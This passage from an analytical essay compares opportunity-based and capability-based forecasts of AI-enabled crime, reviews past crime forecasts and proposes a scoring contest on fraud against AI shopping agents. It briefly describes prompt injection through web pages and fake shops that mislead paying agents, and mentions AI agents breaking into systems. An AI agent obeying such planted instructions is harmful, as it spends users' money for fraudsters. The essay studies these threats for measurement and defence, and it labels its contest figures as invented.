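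Besides generating a track, the offender needs accounts to play it and must avoid detection long enough to get paid. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so few listeners come across them by accident, and it pays no royalties on manipulated streams that it detects. Belfiore reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (July 2026) that Deezer also planned to delete tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months.

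These safeguards could explain why the surge in uploads did not bring a matching surge in streams. But the share of streams could have tripled and still fallen within the 1–3% range, and Deezer can count only the fraud it detects. Deezer estimated the fraudulent share at up to 70% earlier in 2025, and the rise to 85% could reflect better detection as well as more fraud. Deezer also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, because it sells its AI-detection technology to other companies.

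Comparing Deezer with a similar service that had weaker safeguards would be a better test. Deezer says it is the only streaming platform that explicitly labels AI-generated music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Many of them came from other services, so AI music evidently reaches listeners elsewhere, but having an AI track in a playlist is not evidence of fraud. To make the comparison, another large service would have to publish the share of its streams that it finds fraudulent, measured in the same way.

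### Which forecast each case supports

The Grok case fits an opportunity-based forecast best, because the surge followed a change in access and safeguards, while the underlying ability was already being sold. The growth in British losses not covered by the reimbursement rule supports this kind of forecast too, but less strongly, because it could also reflect a shift towards investment scams.

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery fits a capability-based forecast, because offenders moved into video when the technology allowed it.

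The national totals are evidence against any forecast based on AI capability alone, because losses moved in opposite directions in countries where the same models were available. The totals don't measure how much AI added to losses, and record years and changes in reporting make it hard to credit a particular safeguard with lower losses. Deezer's figures are also ambiguous. A capability forecaster could have predicted the large influx of tracks, and an opportunity forecaster could have predicted that most would earn little, but without a comparable service neither can show how AI affected total fraud.

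## Past crime forecasts and how to test new ones

Published forecasts are a stricter test of the two views than comparisons made after the event. Around 2000, British criminologists and officials made several forecasts of the crimes that new products and growing wealth would bring. Since 2018, AI specialists have made others based on what AI could do.

### Three predictions from 1998

Grundy, Rogerson and Pease complained in *Criminology and the crystal ball* that criminologists predicted which offenders would reoffend but rarely which crimes would become common. They expected new products to keep causing crime harvests, the bursts of offending that follow an innovation whose designers ignored crime. They searched a government programme on future technology for its crime implications, questioned experts and extrapolated trends from the British Crime Survey. They then named the euro, the Year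 2000 bug and digital television as likely causes of crime harvests.

They expected the euro to bring a surge in crime "unless very carefully managed". Europol, the EU's police agency, also warned that gangs were already planning to exploit the changeover (Frost 2001). Yet the European Commission's *Review of the introduction of euro notes and coins* (2002) counts only 27 robberies of euro notes and 17 of coins between September and December 2001, while banks were stocking up. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because nobody could legally spend the money until January. The forgery figures are stronger evidence. About 50 crude euro forgeries came to light in January 2002, compared with about 2,000 forged national notes a day in 2001. The European Central Bank's *Biannual information on the counterfeiting of the euro* gives a total of 167,118 for 2002, less than a quarter of the previous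 year's figure for the old currencies.

Counterfeiting rose later. The Jerusalem Post reported a record 413,000 fake notes in one half-year, by which time 16 countries used the euro. That was about 33 for every million genuine notes, compared with 18 in the second half of 2002. The rate had fallen to 16 per million for the whole of 2023, according to Coin World's *European bank reports on euro note counterfeiting* (2024). Since Grundy and her co-authors gave no date or size for the harvest, a supporter could count the later rise as a success. A quiet changeover would also have fitted the forecast, because a supporter could credit it to careful management.

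The Year 2000 bug was a flaw in software that stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 ended. Grundy and colleagues noted that fraudsters were already selling fake fixes, so this part of the forecast was closer to an observation. In July 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled its first such case, against a Canadian telemarketing company that sold stickers that supposedly protected credit cards from the bug, for $100,000. The FTC's consumer alert *Y2K?* describes callers who posed as bank staff and asked customers to move money to a "special account". Nobody appears to have counted these frauds.

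The second prediction about the Y2K bug was that saboteurs would take advantage of it, because people would blame faulty software for any breakdown on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of computer faults in the United States and abroad but no serious disruption, so saboteurs had little cover.

The television forecast was more specific. Burglars would recognise a house with a digital set by its distinctive aerial and steal the set. Shaw, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Crime and the value of stolen goods*, found that the six most stolen kinds of goods in every survey year from 1981 to 2013/14 came from the same nine resaleable kinds, which did not include televisions. This evidence is indirect because the surveys do not single out digital sets, but a large rise in thefts of them would probably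 have shown up. Mobile phones did become more prominent among stolen goods, although Grundy and her co-authors had mentioned them only as an example of an earlier innovation.

### The burglary boom that never came

In April 1999 the British government set up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel to consider how science and society might affect crime up to 20 years ahead, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The panel drew on five task forces of business people, academics, police and others. In *Turning the Corner* (2000), the panel forecast that technology would let individuals commit more far-reaching crimes, that crime would become global faster than the police could respond, that proof of identity would matter more in preventing crime, and that electronic crime would keep growing.

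All four look right 26 years later. One person with a coding tool extorted money from at least 17 organisations, and gangs in Southeast Asia defraud Americans. But the panel gave no quantities, and more electronic crime was a safe prediction in 2000. The panel also made a riskier fifth forecast, that property crime might fall while violent crime rose, partly because people shut out by tighter access controls might become restless. Property crime did fall, but victim surveys in England and Wales show that violence fell too.

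The Home Office (1999) made a forecast that was much easier to check. Its model used the stock of consumer goods as an indicator of opportunity and the number of young men as a count of likely offenders, because recorded burglary had tracked both since the early 1950s. Bennetto (1999), in *Crime to rise by a third during next two years*, reported the projection that burglary would rise by about 26% and theft by about 30% by the end of 2001. Hope (2007), in *Conceptualising the Trend in Burglary in England and Wales*, found that recorded residential burglary fell by about 20% between 1998 and 2001. The burglary projection was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.6 (1.26 ÷ 0.80), while a forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of 1.25.

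Much of the error came from a feature called error correction, which moves forecasts back towards a long-run level of crime that depends on the economy and population. For example, if the model's long-run level is 130, the current level is 100, and a fifth of the gap closes each year, the model predicts a rise of 6 in the first year, even if the number of goods and young men stays the same. If crime no longer follows the economy and population as it used to, the long-run level is wrong and the predicted rise doesn't happen.

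Deadman (2001), in *Forecasting Trends in Recorded Crime*, compared the projections with rival forecasts made in 1999 and identified error correction as the crucial difference. Simple time-series models, which mostly extrapolate from past crime, predicted far fewer burglaries than the projections did. Once the figures for 1998 to 2001 were available, *Forecasting residential burglary* (2003) confirmed that the time-series models had been more accurate.

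In *Assessing the Predictability of Social and Economic Time-Series Data*, Ormerod and Smith tested the Home Office model by giving it the true numbers of goods and young men, so that any error could come only from the model's relationship between those numbers and crime.

| Offence and year | Model's prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, 1997 | −4.3% | −13.6% |
| Burglary, 1998 | −1.1% | −5.0% |
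| Theft, 1997 | +2.7% | −9.5% |
| Theft, 1998 | +3.5% | −1.4% |

All four predictions were too high. The estimated relationship also depended on the years included. A 1% rise in the number of young men was associated with a 1.75% rise in burglary in data up to 1980, but a 1.03% rise in data up to 1995. Ormerod and Smith concluded that 48 annual observations held too little information for any method to predict yearly changes reliably.

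### Forecasts that started from AI

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They considered what AI could already do or might plausibly do within five years, and concluded that it would make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones and make attacks more precisely targeted. One of their main examples was phishing, where AI could produce the personalized messages that used to take attackers hours to write.

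The forecasts were right about the direction of change but placed it too early. Their five-year period ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and almost nobody had written malicious emails with AI before then. They also gave no rates for any offence, so only a near-total absence of AI-enabled crime could have contradicted them.

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) reports a two-day workshop in which 31 people from universities, government and industry rated 20 threats over the next 15 years by harm, criminal profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The last criterion concerns guardians, so the ratings depended on more than AI capability. Participants were most worried about fake audio and video of real people. Their top group also included tailored phishing and driverless vehicles used as weapons, while small burglary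 robots were in the bottom group.

A ranking of 20 threats can be wrong even if it gives no numerical forecasts, because it puts 190 pairs of threats in order and any pair can turn out to be in the wrong order. So far, fake audio and video have become common in fraud, while attacks with driverless vehicles have not become common. However, participants ranked the threats by concern, not expected frequency. Their 20 headings did not include the production of sexual images, the offence for which AI's effect is now clearest.

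Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. The agency handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024 and 429 in the next, but the number it classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. Within the agency's own caseload, volume was flat and impact rose. The figures do not measure AI's effect on either.

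In May 2025 the agency forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That looks too cautious after the AI agents' break-in of July 2026, although the agency did not define "advanced" precisely enough to be sure. On the same scale "unlikely" means roughly a 30% chance, so a single such event would not prove the forecast wrong. Testing the agency's judgement would require many forecasts at that probability, and about three in ten of the events should happen.

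| Forecast | Starting point | Outcome | Precise enough to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grundy and colleagues, euro | Opportunity | Few crimes at first, more forgery later | No |
| Grundy and colleagues, Year 2000 bug | Opportunity | Some fake fixes, no clear opening for sabotage | Partly |
| Grundy and colleagues, digital television | Opportunity | No visible harvest | Yes |
| Foresight Crime Prevention Panel | Technology and society | Electronic crime grew; violence fell | Only on property crime and violence |
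| Home Office, burglary | Goods and young men | Fell 20% instead of rising 26% | Yes |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | AI capability | Most of the change came after five years | Hardly |
| Caldwell and colleagues | AI capability and defences | Top threat common, another still rare | Partly |
| Cyber agency, 2024 | AI capability | Serious incidents rose, total flat | Partly |
| Cyber agency, 2025 | AI capability | Probably too cautious | Partly |

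The Home Office forecast has the largest measurable error partly because it is the only one in the table with a number, a date and an obvious data source. These past forecasts are therefore poor evidence about whether it is more accurate to start from opportunities or from AI capabilities.

### When people heed a warning

Grundy and colleagues wrote that, in the best case, a prediction turns out wrong because people heeded it and prevented the harm. This is a good reason to publish warnings, but it makes them hard to score. If F crimes would have happened without the warning and the response prevents a share r of them, the observed number is

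F × (1 − r)

If 20 crimes are observed, the threat may have been 100 crimes with a response that prevented 80% of them, or 20 crimes with a response that prevented none. Only separate evidence about the response can distinguish the two.

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 bug, and the Los Angeles Times' *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* puts the world's spending at $300 billion to $600 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the effort justified. But its members had heard that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines would fail, and later testing found a rate of 0.001%. Countries that prepared late also had fewer problems than expected. The committee suggested that they had made quick repairs by copying earlier ones. Even so, the original warnings probably exaggerated part of the danger.

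The euro changeover has no such comparison, because all 12 countries introduced the notes on the same day under similar protection. The European Commission credited security measures such as escorts, but it was assessing an operation it had helped to run.

The burglary model was already predicting too much crime for 1997 and 1998, before the Home Office published its warning in November 1999, so a response to the warning cannot explain those errors. Hope also doubts that government programmes did much to reduce burglary, which was falling in many comparable countries. He suggests that households reacted to crime itself by buying security such as window locks, which 82% of the population had, compared with 38% of burglary victims. If so, rising burglary leads to more locks, which later bring burglary down. A forecaster can build this reaction into the model in advance instead of using it afterwards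 to explain away errors.

Officials also have reasons to publish a high forecast. When Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, announced new crime targets alongside the projections, he said the projections were not forecasts of what the government believed would happen. According to Bennetto, an opposition spokesman accused him of preparing the public for bad figures, so that any smaller rise would look like a success.

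A warning can also create the crime it describes. Official warnings and news coverage had made people afraid of the Year 2000 bug, and the company that sold stickers for credit cards relied on its customers' fear.

Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing two numerical forecasts, one assuming safeguards stay as they are and one assuming a named safeguard is in place by a given date. After the year ends, the judges score the forecast whose condition came true.

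### Fraud against people whose AI agents pay

A useful test of the two views needs a crime on which they disagree and for which both sides can get data. Fraud against people who let AI agents shop and pay for them is a good candidate. A user might tell an agent to "buy these shoes for less than £80", and the agent then visits shops and completes the purchase. An offender can set up a fake shop or put instructions to the agent on a web page (prompt injection). Researchers could use the same kind of test for Hughes and colleagues' expectation that crime will follow businesses' use of agents.

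The first step in testing a forecast is to define the outcome. It could be the total money fraudsters receive through payments made by AI agents in one country, whether or not anyone later refunds the customers. Like any fraud total, this would include an unknown amount from crimes committed without AI.

The second task is to choose the data source. Complaints are unsuitable because they depend on what victims notice. Payment firms could mark each payment that an agent makes and report confirmed frauds to a trade body or regulator, but they would have to start before the contest begins. Forecasts could cover one calendar year and be due before it starts. Because official figures change after publication, the judges should use the total reported six months after the year ends.

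Each side then declares its indicators.

| Forecast | Indicator | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Users | Customers whose agent made at least one payment that month |
| Opportunity | Spending limits | Typical amount an agent can spend without asking |
| Opportunity | Who bears losses | Share of fraud losses that falls on the customer, the bank, the shop and the agent's provider |
| Opportunity | Reversal | Hours in which a bank can recall a payment |
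| Capability | Benchmark scores | Share of standard tests in which an AI attacker fools a shopping agent |
| Capability | Cost per task | Price of one complete attempt, including the failures |

Apetrei reports that 31% of consumers in Experian's survey had used AI tools for online shopping and transactions, but only 17% were comfortable relying on AI for financial decisions. A forecaster who used the 31% figure would overestimate the number of targets, because someone who only asks a chatbot to compare kettles gives a fraudster no access to money.

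The effect of liability is also uncertain. If banks bear the losses, they have a reason to check payments, but customers may take less care. Someone forecasting from opportunities has to say beforehand which effect will be larger.

Benchmark scores have a similar complication, because better AI helps both attackers and defenders. A stronger model can write a more convincing fake shop, but it can also make a shopping agent harder to fool. The test should therefore pit the attackers' best available model against the agents that customers actually use.

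Dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate gives the average cost of a successful deception. If an attempt costs 10p and 2% succeed, each success costs £5. If the cost of an attempt falls to 2.5p and the success rate rises to 5%, each success costs 50p. The capability forecaster still has to estimate how many more attempts offenders will make at the lower cost.

### A contest with invented numbers

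As an example with invented numbers, suppose fraudsters took £5 million through agents' payments in one year and £10 million in the next, when a million people used the agents. Three forecasters now make predictions for Year 1 of the contest.

The opportunity forecaster expects three million users. Providers have announced lower spending limits, which should cut the average loss by 40%, and a new right to recall payments should stop a quarter of the remaining losses:

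£10 million × 3 × 0.6 × 0.75 = £13.5 million

The capability forecaster sees AI attackers' success rate in tests rise from 2% to 5% and expects cheaper attempts to double their number:

£10 million × 2.5 × 2 = £50 million

The trend forecaster ignores both sets of indicators and assumes that losses will double again, to £20 million. The actual figure is £18 million.

In Year 2 the opportunity forecaster expects 50% more users and no change in safeguards, which gives £27 million. The capability forecaster expects both the success rate and the number of attempts to double, which gives £72 million. The trend forecaster expects Year 1's 80% growth to repeat, which gives £32.4 million. The actual figure is £60 million.

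Each error factor is again a ratio, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The average over two years is the square root of the product of the two factors.

| Forecast | Year 1, £m | Error factor | Year 2, £m | Error factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13.5 | 1.33 | 27.0 | 2.22 | 1.72 |
| Capability | 50.0 | 2.78 | 72.0 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| Trend | 20.0 | 1.11 | 32.4 | 1.85 | 1.43 |
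| Actual | 18.0 | | 60.0 | | |

The opportunity forecaster is more accurate in the first year, and the capability forecaster does better in the second. Over both years the opportunity forecaster is slightly more accurate, but the trend forecaster beats both. Without the trend forecast, the judges would have declared the opportunity forecaster the winner and missed that its indicators had made its prediction worse than the trend alone.

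The judges should also rerun each forecast with the true values of its indicators, as Ormerod and Smith did with the burglary model. If Year 1 actually had four million users, the opportunity forecaster's formula gives exactly £18 million. The forecaster understood how losses depend on users and safeguards but misjudged how quickly people would adopt the agents. A capability forecaster could likewise be right about how much crime follows when a model reaches a given test score but wrong about how soon a model reaches it.

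### Too few years and mixed models

Two years of results cannot separate skill from luck. If the opportunity and capability forecasters are equally good, each has an even chance of being closer in any one year. The chance that one of them, whichever it is, wins every year for n years is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If two forecasting methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins every yearly comparison is 25% after three years and about 6% after five. It falls below 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, only after six straight wins. By then, AI models and payment rules may both have changed so much that the result is a poor guide to the following year.

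Running the contest in several countries at once gives more results, but fewer than it seems to, because the same AI models are available in all of them. If the forecast errors of n countries have a correlation of ρ, the countries carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten countries with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Countries also differ much more in their payment rules than in the AI that offenders can use, so this design tests the opportunity indicators better than the capability indicators. Comparing shopping services whose agents run on different models would help to correct the imbalance.

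Using both sets of indicators is the sensible choice for a forecaster who only wants an accurate number. The simplest method is to multiply the two forecasts and take the square root. In the example, this gives £26.0 million for Year 1 and £44.1 million for Year 2, with an average error factor of 1.40. That is better than either forecast alone and marginally better than the trend, because one forecast was too low and the other too high in both years.

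With the mixed forecast, the judges can report how much each set of indicators improves a forecast that already uses the other, instead of naming a winner. Here, the mixed forecast has an average error factor of 1.40, compared with 1.72 for the opportunity forecast alone and 1.83 for the capability forecast alone.

More complex mixtures need more data. A regression with a starting level and a weight for each of two indicators has three unknowns, so it will normally fit three years of data perfectly even if neither indicator matters. The number of users and the attackers' test scores will probably also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The weights could shift with each new year of data, as the estimated effect of young men on burglary did. Forecasters should therefore agree on equal weights before the first forecast and keep them until the contest has run for many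 years.
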